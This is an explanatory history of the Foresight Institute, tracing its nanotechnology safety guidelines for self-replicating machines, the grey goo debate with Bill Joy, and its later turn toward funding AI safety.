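# How the Foresight Institute moved from nanotechnology guidelines to AI safety

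## What was the Foresight Institute founded to do?

The Foresight Institute is a small American nonprofit based in San Francisco. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in 1986 to prepare the world for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build things of any size while controlling where each molecule goes. Nobody can do this yet. Since 2023 the institute has also run a grant programme for AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through technical research, better security or coordination between developers.

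Drexler is an engineer who had been thinking about molecular machinery since the late 1970s. Peterson studied chemistry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Drexler also earned his degrees. Some accounts name James C. Bennett as a third founder, though *1989*, the Foresight Institute's short history of its first conference, lists him as a founding board member. Many of the first members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space. Forty years after its founding, the Foresight Institute lists Peterson as interim president and Bennett as a director. It notes in its archive that Drexler is no longer associated with it.

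Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a work of popular science, in the spring of 1986, and the founders set up the institute at the same time to pursue the book's theme. The book already contained most of what the institute later hoped for and worried about.

### Assemblers and replicators

Drexler started from the observation that the arrangement of atoms determines whether they make sand or a computer chip, healthy or diseased tissue. Ordinary manufacturing, from stone tools onward, moves atoms in huge numbers at once. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that tiny machines might place them one at a time. In a 1981 technical paper, Drexler proposed redesigning proteins, the working parts of living cells, to hold reactive chemical groups in exact positions. Engineers would use these proteins to build better machines, then repeat the process over several generations. Cells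 were his evidence that molecular machinery can exist. They are weaker evidence that engineers can build a general-purpose version out of something like diamond, and critics including the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley later argued that engineers cannot.

Drexler called the central machine an assembler, a molecular-scale device that builds structures by guiding chemical reactions to chosen places. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reproduce his description at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A box supports a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a reader turns the bumps on a molecular tape into movements of the arm, much as punched paper tape used to drive machine tools. Conveyors bring up fuel and groups of atoms, the arm pushes each group into place, and a chemical reaction bonds it there. Drexler assumed a rate of a million atoms a second because fast enzymes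 already process almost a million molecules a second. He claimed very broad abilities for these machines, but *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a reference work on medical nanotechnology, cites his statement that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

A replicator is a machine that can make copies of itself, with or without outside help. To become one, an assembler also needs a tape that holds the machine's blueprint, a tape reader, devices to process raw chemicals, probably a small computer, and a steady supply of materials and energy.

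### Sixty-eight billion in ten hours

Drexler estimated that all these parts would come to fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave room for error. Placing a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. He asked the reader to imagine one such machine in a bottle of chemicals.

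Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying. Every copy also makes copies, so the population doubles each round and reaches 2ⁿ after *n* rounds, whereas the first machine alone would make only 36 copies. For *n* = 36, the population is 68,719,476,736, which agrees with the "over 68 billion" in the book.

The count is more alarming than the quantity. If every atom weighs as much as a carbon atom, one replicator has a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and all 68 billion of them together would hardly be visible. The growth becomes serious in the twenty hours after that:

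| Rounds of copying | Time elapsed | Replicators | Combined mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg |
| 36 | 10 hours | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 milligrams |
| 66 | 18 hours 20 minutes | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 106 | 29 hours 27 minutes | 8.1 × 10³¹ | 1.6 × 10¹² tonnes, more than all the carbon in living things |

Drexler's further remark that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day is arithmetically correct, but as a forecast it leaves out nearly all the limits on a growing population. Drexler knew this, and added that the bottle would run dry long before the numbers became astronomical.

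The bottle also supplies much of what the machine would otherwise have to make for itself. *Engines of Creation* belongs to a long literature on self-copying machines. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter reviewing that literature, describes copying as always a joint product of the machine and its surroundings. The less the surroundings supply, the more complicated the machine has to be. A replicator that lives on prepared chemicals is therefore much easier to design than one that must feed itself on leaves and soil.

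### Grey goo

Drexler worried about the harder kind of machine. He imagined artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that spread on the wind and reduce the living world to dust within days. This is the grey goo scenario, in which runaway replicators consume the living world as raw material. The replicators need not be grey or gooey. Drexler explained that the name emphasizes that something able to wipe out life might still be less interesting than a species of crabgrass. He concluded, "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." People later called a danger on this scale an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

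Fourteen years after the book, Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, made a first attempt to calculate how fast this could happen in the actual biosphere instead of the bottle. ("Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of an ecosystem.) He first assumed that copying time was the only limit, which gave a worse result than Drexler's. A smaller replicator of 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds could convert the carbon of the living world in about two hours. Freitas then added the other limits to the calculation.

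Heat matters most. Separating the machines from their fuel supply does not help, because chemical work at this scale gives off waste heat. Freitas assumed about 100 megajoules per kilogram of material. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner. Living matter also stores less energy than diamond, so the replicators might run out of fuel before converting all the carbon.

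Scarce elements would also slow replication. The designs that Freitas examined contain between 4 and 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body contains about 0.2 per cent, and waiting for enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long. Distance limits how fast replicators can spread. Drifting on the wind at ten metres a second, they would take about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only six hours from ten thousand evenly spaced ones. Distance therefore restrains an accident, which begins in one place, far more than an attack launched from many.

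Freitas's figures rest on paper designs, and he worked for Zyvex, one of the first nanotechnology companies. Even if his figures are right, most of the limits he describes would slow the catastrophe without ruling it out, so they offer comfort only if somebody is keeping watch. His argument about accidents is more reassuring. A machine that can digest every kind of living thing would take a long and deliberate effort to design, so it is very unlikely to escape from a laboratory by bad luck. A later outside review, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, agreed that someone would have to design such machines on purpose, and GiveWell was highly uncertain whether anyone could. It was more confident that the technology would make new weapons easier to develop and cheap to produce in quantity. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler similarly put the chief danger in what people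 would choose to do with the technology under economic and strategic competition.

### To hasten and to prepare

Drexler still thought that developing the technology in the open, and having society ready when it arrived, was safer than banning it. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the Foresight Institute's account of its own history up to 2017, outlines his reasoning in *Engines of Creation*. He argued that commercial and military competition pushes technology toward whatever physical law permits, and that when a country bans a dangerous but valuable technology, the work moves underground or abroad.

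To prepare for nanotechnology, Drexler proposed sealed laboratories for risky experiments and assemblers that could make only approved products. He wanted a large consortium to develop the core technology openly, so that rival states would have less reason to suspect one another of preparing for war. He also wanted better ways to settle technical disputes, including "fact forums" in which an impartial and knowledgeable jury would establish the scientific facts before anyone argued about policy.

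The institute therefore aimed from the beginning both to hasten molecular nanotechnology and to prepare for its dangers. *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the institute's press release announcing its safety guidelines, repeats Drexler's hope that by the time the breakthroughs caught public attention, "a sound set of ideas has been hammered out and has begun to spread".

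"Stewardship" is a fair name for this combination. According to Small Times' *Drexler Warns Terror Symposium* (2001), Drexler told a meeting on science and terrorism that extremely powerful and dangerous technologies needed stewards who understood both their promise and their peril. The people who want the technology and understand it best are to guide its development and draft its first rules, so a steward in this sense is not a neutral regulator. Ralph Merkle, a Zyvex scientist and adviser to the institute, made the political case in the 2000 press release, arguing that democracies should maintain vigorous research, partly to allow informed public discussion and partly to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes.

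The case for hurrying depends on the premise that restraint cannot hold, and it would lose most of its force if the main powers could agree to stop and could check on one another. By 2004 the computer scientist Bill Joy, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama had all called for a moratorium, according to a paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). The same paper names Foresight among the groups formed to deal with the ethical issues, so at least some outsiders took the preparing half of its mission seriously.

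The two aims could also conflict. Describing how a technology might end the world can discourage scientists from working on it, and the Foresight Institute concedes that the grey goo scenario became a major obstacle to scientists' taking Drexler's proposal seriously.

The institute's first conference on nanotechnology, held in Palo Alto on 27–29 October 1989, covered both aims. About 150 invited participants came from three continents. Drexler opened by warning that the United States must join in or fall behind. Researchers from IBM, DuPont and Bell Labs presented work on imaging atoms, designing proteins and building tiny transistors. Merkle spoke on how to control self-replicating systems, Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology well, and Arthur Kantrowitz argued for open rather than classified research.

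### A body without a laboratory

The institute worked mainly through conferences like this one. It held two more in 1991 and 1992, then seventeen technical conferences between 1993 and 2014. It also held smaller meetings for members who had pledged five years of support, and published a newsletter, *Foresight Update*. Drexler and Peterson wrote a second popular book, *Unbounding the Future* (1991), with Gayle Pergamit.

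The Foresight Institute's prizes reward other people's research. The first Feynman Prize, in 1993, went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student who had modelled a molecular tool for removing single hydrogen atoms. The second, in 1995, went to the chemist Nadrian Seeman for building cubes and other solid shapes out of DNA. The institute also offers a larger prize of $250,000 to the first team to build both a working nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale computing device. As of 2017, nobody had claimed it.

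The institute has no laboratory. When people in its circle wanted to fund research directly, they formed a separate nonprofit in 1991, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Foresight called itself an "educational organization" in 2000. It now calls itself a research organisation, but it works through grants, events, prizes and fellowships, and its staff page lists about a dozen people. Such an organisation can bring people together, pay some of them and draft rules, but it can't make anyone follow those rules. It can also change its subject much more easily than a laboratory with specialised equipment could.

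### The apparent switch

The institute was called the Foresight Nanotech Institute from 2005 to 2009, and it now funds work on AI safety. Much of that field is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. It may be too simple to say that the institute shifted its worry to AI because the nanotechnology people feared failed to arrive and AI did.

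The institute may have changed less than its move from nanotechnology to AI suggests. Its own history, written around 2017, gives AGI a central place beside nanotechnology in the vision on which Drexler and Peterson founded it. By then, though, AI was already on the workshop programme, and the institute had some motive to find AI in its past. The institute also still supports work on molecular machines. AI safety is a new line of work if the founding aim was to bring about molecular manufacturing, but it may be just the next case if the aim was to prepare society for whatever powerful technology came next. The institute's guidelines, conference programmes, grant calls and tax filings are the sources for judging how much it changed, which of its ideas about replicators survived the move to AI, and whether so small an organisation can represent a wider shift of concern.

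## What did its guidelines on self-replicating machines require?

The Foresight Guidelines are the institute's draft rules for safe nanotechnology. Their central requirement is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the other technical rules describe ways to build a machine that meets this requirement. The rules were all voluntary, and nobody knew how to build the machines they covered.

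### From Monterey to version 3.7

Twelve people started the draft at a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing sponsored the workshop. The participants were Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, Bennett, Neil Jacobstein, University of Tennessee law professor Glenn Reynolds, Mark Miller, Tanya Jones, Greg Burch, Pat Parker, Ed Niehaus and Philippe Van Nedervelde. Jacobstein, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, became the main author. Both sponsors wanted the technology to succeed, so drafting the guidelines was stewardship in Drexler's sense.

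The drafters modeled their guidelines on the safety rules for recombinant DNA that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in the 1970s, soon after biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. In *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, a talk he gave at Stanford in January 2000, Jacobstein said this model was attractive because researchers had set themselves strict limits early, found them too conservative, and relaxed them as they gained experience. The Monterey group added that privately funded laboratories kept submitting their experiments for review even though nobody required them to.

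The comparison is weaker than the drafters made it sound. Biologists were already splicing genes when they wrote their rules, so they could soon check their fears against results. The NIH could refuse to fund a laboratory that ignored the rules, while the Foresight Institute had no comparable power over anyone. James Von Ehr, the president of Zyvex, proposed a remedy when his company became the guidelines' first corporate supporter. Freitas and Merkle quote him as urging grant-making agencies, even military ones, to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before they funded advanced work.

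The group revised its draft through 1999, and Merkle attached a copy to his testimony to Congress that June. Its members were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the decision urgent. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are dangerous in a way that earlier weapons were not, because their products can copy themselves. He called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. Markoff (2000) covered the essay as news on 13 March, the day it went on sale, and presented Joy as departing from his industry's usual optimism.

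Joy had spoken at the institute's 1989 conference. Freitas wrote his paper on global ecophagy partly in response to Joy's essay, and the institute posted a notice on its *thinking about nanotech accidents* page asking members to read or skim it before the next gathering. Jacobstein led a session at that gathering, in May 2000, on version 3.6 of the guidelines. Joy, the best-known advocate of giving up the technology, took part by invitation and made several suggestions, including that developers should have to carry insurance. Jacobstein worked the comments into version 3.7, which the institute published for open review in June.

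### How each rule interrupts copying

To spread uncontrollably, a replicator must find materials and energy outside the laboratory, follow a set of instructions, and make working copies of itself. Its copies must do the same for many generations. The design would probably also have to change, since a machine built for a tank of prepared chemicals is badly suited to the outdoors. The rules in version 3.7 block different parts of this process.

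The most obvious safeguard is to control the machine's supply of materials. A designer can make it depend absolutely on one artificial fuel, or on an artificial "vitamin", a component that the machine needs but cannot make or find in nature. Outside its tank, such a machine would be unable to finish a copy of itself even if it were surrounded by usable carbon. The safeguard works as long as no natural substance can replace the missing one.

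Designers can also control a machine through its instructions. Drexler's assembler carries its own blueprint on a molecular tape. In a broadcast design, the machine stores no blueprint and a computer elsewhere transmits the instructions, so the machine stops building when it leaves the signal's range. Freitas and Merkle thought that combining broadcast control with vitamin dependence would remove almost any possibility of the machine copying itself outside a highly artificial setting. Jacobstein's talk included a simpler version of the idea, a device that switches itself off unless something holds it on, much as some machines stop when the operator's foot leaves the pedal.

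Version 3.7 prescribes encryption for any replicators that still carry their own blueprints. When a living cell copies its DNA with one letter wrong, the offspring usually still works and very occasionally works better, and natural selection depends on such offspring. A machine with an encrypted blueprint would copy the encrypted text and decode it only to build from it. One wrong character in the copy would turn the decoded plan into nonsense, so the offspring could build nothing and selection would have no slightly altered, working machines to favour. The designer would need a cipher that spreads a single error through the entire plan, because many common ciphers work on short blocks and would spoil only the block containing the mistake.

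Encryption also protects against theft, since a person who steals the instructions still needs the key. Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the guidelines and wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar to keep viruses from hijacking them. He also thought the rules were "a bit too cautious".

Surprisingly, Version 3.7 only "discourages" evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system and mutation outside sealed laboratories. Under another rule, any replicated information should be free of errors, which no physical copying process can guarantee. The guidelines therefore depend heavily on the encrypted blueprint to make the remaining errors harmless.

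Termination dates limit how long copying can continue, but only if every copy inherits the same deadline. If each new machine starts a fresh lifespan, the population keeps growing even as older machines shut down on schedule. A related rule would route control signals through the whole device, so that parts broken off or removed do not function by themselves.

Audit trails record where a machine came from and what it has made. They don't block any step of the copying, but they would help investigators trace a leak and give developers a reason to prevent one.

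### A leak, worked through

Suppose an engineer accidentally washes 1,000 of Drexler's billion-atom replicators down a drain. Each takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. Each carries enough vitamin for ten further copies and shares what is left with its offspring. All of them stop working three hours after the leak. This example makes the generous assumption that the drain supplies everything else they need.

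The machines receive their instructions by broadcast, and the signal does not reach the drain, so copying stops during the first round and leaves some unfinished parts. If somebody broke the rules and gave them an on-board blueprint, they could keep copying until their vitamin ran out. They hold 10,000 units between them and each new machine uses one, so the population could not exceed 11,000. Repeated doubling would bring it to 8,000 in three rounds, and the last 3,000 units would run out in the fourth. If the drain contained a substitute for the vitamin, the three-hour clock would be the only remaining limit, and it would allow ten complete rounds.

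| Safeguards that fail | What stops the copying | Working devices at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No instructions arrive | 1,000 |
| Broadcast | The vitamin runs out after about 67 minutes | 11,000 |
| Broadcast and vitamin | The termination date arrives after three hours | 1,024,000 |
| All three | Heat, scarce materials or human action | No designed limit |

The million devices in the third case would together weigh about 20 billionths of a gram. The termination date is still the weakest of the three safeguards, because it limits only how long the machines can replicate and, unlike a vitamin, sets no direct limit on their number. With a deadline of one day instead of three hours, the same machines would have time for 86 rounds, and unchecked doubling would bring them to about 1.5 billion tonnes.

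Layers like these protect well against accidents. If three safeguards each failed independently in one leak out of a thousand, all three would fail together in one out of a billion. The calculation doesn't apply to someone who wants the machines to spread, because that person would leave out every safeguard.

### How much warning there would be

The outcome of a deliberate release depends on how soon people notice it and what they can do about it. Freitas calculated both. Replication would be fast at first, but waste heat would slow the later stages. If replicators copied themselves every 100 seconds and the planet's average surface temperature could rise no higher than about 27°C, they would reach that limit after converting only 0.001% of living matter. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. Existing instruments could also detect replicators growing on the sea floor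 once there were about 20,000 tonnes of them worldwide, because they would warm the bottom water. By then they would have used less than a billionth of the ocean's non-living carbon.

Machines in the air would leave much less time. Freitas considered a "grey dust" of solar-powered replicators that build themselves almost entirely from atmospheric gases and eventually block out the sun. Dust made of the smallest replicators able to survive ultraviolet light would grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every 2,750 seconds. Instruments could detect it when it covered 1% of the sky. It would then have to grow a hundredfold to cover the whole sky, which would take 2,750 × ln(100) seconds, or about three and a half hours.

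This calculation gives two days for the whole process to run from a single machine, but it leaves out the month its descendants would need to drift around the world. Even if the machines were released at a hundred points, the wind would take three days to spread them.

Freitas proposed using tiny, non-replicating flying robots to carry a fine mesh through the atmosphere and strain out the dust. Each sweep would take about 24 hours, and launching 88 kilograms of robots from each of a million sites, about one per town, would be enough. Because a sweep takes much longer than three and a half hours, the sky might still go dark. Freitas argued that the defenders could then catch up, because the dust would have run short of sunlight and stopped growing exponentially.

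Defenders would need advanced nanotechnology to make the robots, and would have to have them in position beforehand. The same applies to his most ambitious scheme, a census in which 10²¹ microscopic monitors would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. The monitors would have a combined volume of 1,000 cubic metres and draw 10 gigawatts. For the near term, he recommended infrared satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, a research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage for themselves.

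*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply from May 2000, argued that even if Freitas were right in every detail, his paper would not show that there is a safe path to nanotechnology. It said that armies would have better fighter aircraft and large numbers of nuclear weapons before anyone could build replicators to eat the biosphere, and that humanity would have to survive those weapons first. Rules for replicators do little to reduce that earlier danger.

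### Who may have the tools

The guidelines' policy rules were meant to limit dangerous capabilities to careful people without creating a large regulator. Industry would govern itself as far as possible, within the minimum legal framework needed for safety. Anyone could have the products of molecular manufacturing unless they threatened global security, but only "responsible actors" who had agreed to follow the guidelines could have the means of developing new ones. For example, a hospital could freely buy a medical device, but only approved developers could have the equipment for designing new molecular machines.

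Developers who refused to comply would lose access to patents, technology and markets where possible. The strength of that threat depends on the approved group's lead, since a developer who is ahead of the group has little to gain from joining. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as responsible. In version 6 of the rules, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) acknowledged "obvious difficulties" in agreeing on this.

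Joy had proposed that developers should have to carry insurance. Version 3.7 is milder and says only that insurers could offer discounts to organisations that certify their compliance. Either arrangement would give insurers a reason to inspect laboratories and might discourage ordinary carelessness, but neither could cover the worst case. Joy acknowledged this in a note to his essay, where he quoted a paper that David Forrest wrote for an MIT course in 1989 and that the Foresight Institute keeps in its archive. Under strict liability, Forrest argued, a developer pays for any harm regardless of fault. No developer could pay for destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology at all.

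The guidelines relied on voluntary compliance at first, but the drafters wanted later versions to be specific enough to support enforceable law, with certified laboratories, random inspections and stiff penalties. They also warned that overly strict rules would push the work underground. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) examined prohibition, confinement to the military, and modest regulation of civilian research, and its evaluation includes a section headed "Overregulation Produces Underregulation".

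### The ban that almost works

The Monterey participants did not endorse a treaty, though they acknowledged reasonable arguments on both sides. They argued against prohibition on the grounds that a 100% effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it.

Nobody measured that figure, and the argument depends on what it is a percentage of. If a ban stopped all but one small laboratory out of ten thousand, that laboratory would lose the instruments, suppliers and published results that the other 9,999 would have provided. A replicator able to eat living things would be hard to design, as Freitas argued, and a lone laboratory might never manage it. A large state's secret weapons programme could, but a ban that failed to stop such a programme would leave far more than 0.01% of the danger. In most versions,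 the claim understates what a nearly complete ban would achieve, because it is based only on the number of violators and not on how much the ban would slow their work.

Its argument about the consequences of a single success is stronger. Unlike a better tank built in secret, a free-living replicator can copy itself, so a group that builds one may soon have billions. This is also a problem for voluntary guidelines, because even if 99.99% of developers followed them, the other 0.01% could ignore them and would have a thriving industry to learn from and buy from.

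The main difference between the two policies is in defence. Freitas and Merkle argued that trying to block the research would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and would mainly hold back responsible groups working on countermeasures. A law-abiding country that gave up the technology would lack defences such as the nets and cell monitors. Allowing development has a large advantage over a ban that some groups evade only if such defences work. Otherwise, the slower pace under a ban starts to look attractive.

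Joy thought the guidelines would not work. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had proposed an "active shield" against replicators, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that nothing could prevent the shield from attacking the biosphere. He also thought it easier to find destructive uses for nanotechnology than constructive ones. Because using this kind of knowledge requires no rare material like uranium and anyone can copy it, he argued that a society that wants to stop the technology must do so before the knowledge exists.

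He cited arms control as evidence that people can stop developing a dangerous technology. The United States unilaterally gave up developing biological weapons because it realised that others could easily copy whatever it invented, and international conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. In version 6 of the guidelines, Jacobstein drew the opposite lesson, writing that states had violated the biological weapons treaty on a massive scale from the beginning. He conceded that controls on nuclear weapons had partly worked, but attributed this to the scarcity of the raw materials, whereas molecular manufacturing would use carbon, which is abundant.

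Jacobstein has the stronger argument on this point. Joy wanted verification similar to that for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system to expand. Joy also admitted that the new technologies have no clear line between commercial and military uses, and that verification gets harder as forbidden work looks more like legitimate work. To address these problems, he proposed openness, new protections for trade secrets, and scientists willing to report their colleagues. These measures are not impossible, but all of them would have to work in commercial laboratories around the world.

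The two camps agreed on more than their slogans suggest. Freitas's moratorium would relinquish one class of machine, and Freitas and Merkle later wrote that the law should prohibit any replicator that is not inherently safe. They disagreed with Joy about how much else to relinquish. A narrow ban gives up little and might win wide agreement, but inspectors would struggle to distinguish a forbidden replicator project from permitted manufacturing research. A ban on the whole field would be easier to check, but governments and companies would have to give up so much that few would sign it.

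The wider proposal did find supporters. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits Joy's essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, ETC, later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

### From rules to scorecards

In 2004 the Foresight Institute released version 4 of its guidelines. Jacobstein had rewritten them as three checklists after noticing that companies and government bodies increasingly used self-assessment to control quality. Users score themselves from 0 to 5 on each item.

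| Checklist | Best score | Items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals | 40 | Follow professional guidelines; consider environmental and health effects in advance; respect accepted environmental and public health practice; plan for a product's whole life cycle; use no self-replicating machines in molecular manufacturing; resolve technical controversies quickly and openly; avoid other self-replicating systems except in approved, controlled circumstances; keep the designs of any replicator secure and weigh alternatives fairly |
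| Industry | 40 | Regulate itself according to each technology's risks; distinguish replicators from other machines and products; use no replicators in manufacturing; limit proliferation and keep audit trails; encrypt instructions; avoid replicators except in approved, controlled circumstances; make any replicator depend on things found only where people deliberately supply them; make any replicator incapable of evolving |
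| Government | 55 | Regulate different nanotechnologies differently; write specific rules that encourage safer designs; give regulators clear duties and the minimum effective powers; support insurance discounts and make inspection a condition of using advanced systems; leave non-replicating systems and products open unless they pose a specific risk; restrict deliberate misuse internationally; apply legal liability and prosecution; confine replicating manufacturing to responsible actors; put those who ignore the guidelines at a substantial disadvantage; develop best practice with industry; fund research on environmental models, safeguards and defences |

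The biggest change in version 4 is that designers should leave replicators out of manufacturing. Version 3.7 treated them as something to make safe. By 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued that factories of specialised molecular tools would be simpler and more efficient, and version 4 reflects their view. A machine removed from such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". Version 4 keeps rules for replicators in case somebody builds one anyway, and requires that any replicator be incapable of evolving, which version 3.7 had only discouraged. It also merges broadcast control and vitamins into a single item about deliberate supply, and drops termination dates.

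The scoring is the weak part. Every item carries the same weight, so a company could build a replicator able to live in the wild, give itself zero on the three items it plainly violates, and still claim 25 points out of 40. Version 4 sets no passing mark and names nobody to check the answers. The institute said that precise scoring was unnecessary at that stage, and that it wanted to move the discussion from loose recommendations towards self-assessment. The checklists can serve that purpose by showing conscientious engineers what to consider, but they would not restrain careless ones.

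Version 4 was also clearer about treaties. An analysis by Reynolds's law students suggested that existing arms-control agreements might not cover weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Version 4 stated that treaties might be appropriate for particular weapons, but described the underlying technology as a means of production that did not belong on a list of arms. The participants still did not endorse any specific treaty.

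### Autonomous replicators and an immune system

Jacobstein completed version 6 in April 2006, and Forrest referred to it that month at a Senate committee's discussion of nanotechnology regulation. The new version kept the three scorecards. In *Foresight nanotech R&D guidelines: new version released*, Christine Peterson announced several new and reworded guidelines that responded to published criticism.

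Version 6 (2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains the equipment to build machines like itself, the instructions for doing so and the means to interpret them. The wording is almost unchanged from version 4 (2004), which applied it to replicators in general. Under that earlier definition, a machine that receives its instructions by broadcast was not a replicator. Version 6 calls it a non-autonomous replicator, which responsible organisations might use in medicine, environmental monitoring or security.

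The definition does not fully match the safeguards. It covers equipment and instructions but not nutrients, so a machine that carries its own blueprint but cannot work without an artificial vitamin still counts as autonomous, although Jacobstein elsewhere presents vitamin dependence as an inherently safe design. The definition also applies to only one device at a time. A machine with no blueprint would count as non-autonomous even if it could build copies of the transmitter that sends its instructions, and the two together could spread without human help.

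Jacobstein was more open in this version about the limits of design rules. He wrote that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and that terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, engineer replicators that spread in the natural environment. He therefore proposed an "immune system" to detect and deactivate hostile replicators, comparing it to the body's defences and to antivirus software. The proposal was similar to the shield that Joy had criticised six years earlier, and Joy was among those who commented on the guidelines or their risks before version 5. Jacobstein accepted the substance of Joy's objection, acknowledging that skilled attackers could turn the system against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease, and that attack and defence might keep adapting to each other, as predators and prey do. He concluded that the defences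 would need several redundant layers and constant improvement.

Some of the defenders might be non-autonomous replicators, which creates a problem that the 2000 rules had avoided. A replicator that needs a special fuel or signal is safe because the outside world supplies neither. To protect a forest or a city with such replicators, operators would have to supply the fuel or signal there, and any escaped or hijacked machine of the same design could then use it too. Freitas had preferred defenders that cannot copy themselves. Huge numbers of them would have to be ready before an attack, but no one would have to make the natural environment more hospitable to replicators.

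## Why did the guidelines lose their place in the institute's work?

When Christine Peterson announced version 6 in April 2006, she invited comments for the next version, but the institute's archive contains none. Lewis (2009), in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, still called the 2006 text current. James Lewis was in a position to know, because he had posted it on the institute's website. The institute didn't renounce its rules and still listed "R&D guidelines" among its activities in January 2008, but by then it was putting its effort into other work.

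The guidelines had already failed in their main aim, which, according to Jacobstein, was to get the organisations that fund nanotechnology research to endorse and adopt them. He named none that had done so, and wrote that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". The one known corporate supporter, Zyvex, had ties to the institute, as its founder, James Von Ehr, was on the institute's board by 2008. Jacobstein was more positive about the drafters' other aim, to start a useful discussion among researchers and policy makers.

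Congress came closer to the guidelines' subject than any company did. In December 2003 it ordered the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, to assess whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The topics listed in the U.S. Code include self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption and defensive technologies, which are nearly the same topics that version 3.7 covers. Merkle had given Congress a copy of the guidelines in 1999, so they may have had some influence, but the law does not mention them and required only a study.

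Voluntary rules for products already on sale did little better. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology policy making* (2013) summarises a survey of such schemes by Claire Auplat, a business school professor. A British scheme that asked organisations to report on their nanomaterials drew 13 submissions in two years. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected 240 submissions from 180 companies for a similar programme, but in 2008 it listed only nine companies that had sent anything.

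A code run by Swiss retailers had more force than the Foresight Institute's guidelines. Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini (2010) explain in *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices* that its signatories included Coop and Migros, and that a supplier who withheld safety data could lose access to much of the Swiss market. The institute had no such buying power, and its guidelines covered machines that nobody was making.

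### A factory without replicators

In June 2004 Drexler himself removed much of the reason for the rules when he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*.

They begin by arguing that one molecular machine handles so little material that useful production needs enormous numbers of them. The cheap way to make that many is to have machines build more machines, and productive capacity can then grow exponentially. Drexler modeled his early designs on living cells, so he had assumed that each machine would be a complete replicator.

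Phoenix and Drexler argued that a system can grow even if none of its parts can reproduce. An industry can make more drills and presses even though no drill can make another drill. A nanofactory, a fixed installation of specialised molecular machines, could likewise make every part of a second nanofactory even though none of its machines could copy itself. The smallest machines would bond molecules into blocks and larger ones would join the blocks, an arrangement Merkle had worked out and called convergent assembly. If each stage joined eight cubes into one cube twice as wide, 20 stages would turn 100-nanometre blocks into a product about ten centimetres across.

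Growth could still be explosive. If a one-kilogram nanofactory took a day to make another, and each copy did the same, there would be 2³⁰ of them after 30 days, or about 1.07 billion. But they would weigh more than a million tonnes. People would have had to deliver that much raw material, along with power and instructions, and the growth would stop if the deliveries did.

A runaway replicator would need to move about, live on natural resources and keep working as its design slowly changed. A nanofactory would need none of these abilities, each of which makes a machine more complicated without helping a manufacturer. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments could prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator without losing the benefits of the technology.

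Somebody would therefore have to build such a machine on purpose, "with great difficulty and little incentive". An attacker would have easier options, because a nanofactory could cheaply make large numbers of more ordinary weapons. So Phoenix and Drexler wanted people to treat the danger as a matter of military competition and arms control. Reynolds, who had helped draft the guidelines, had written a year earlier that the real problem was "not accident, but abuse".

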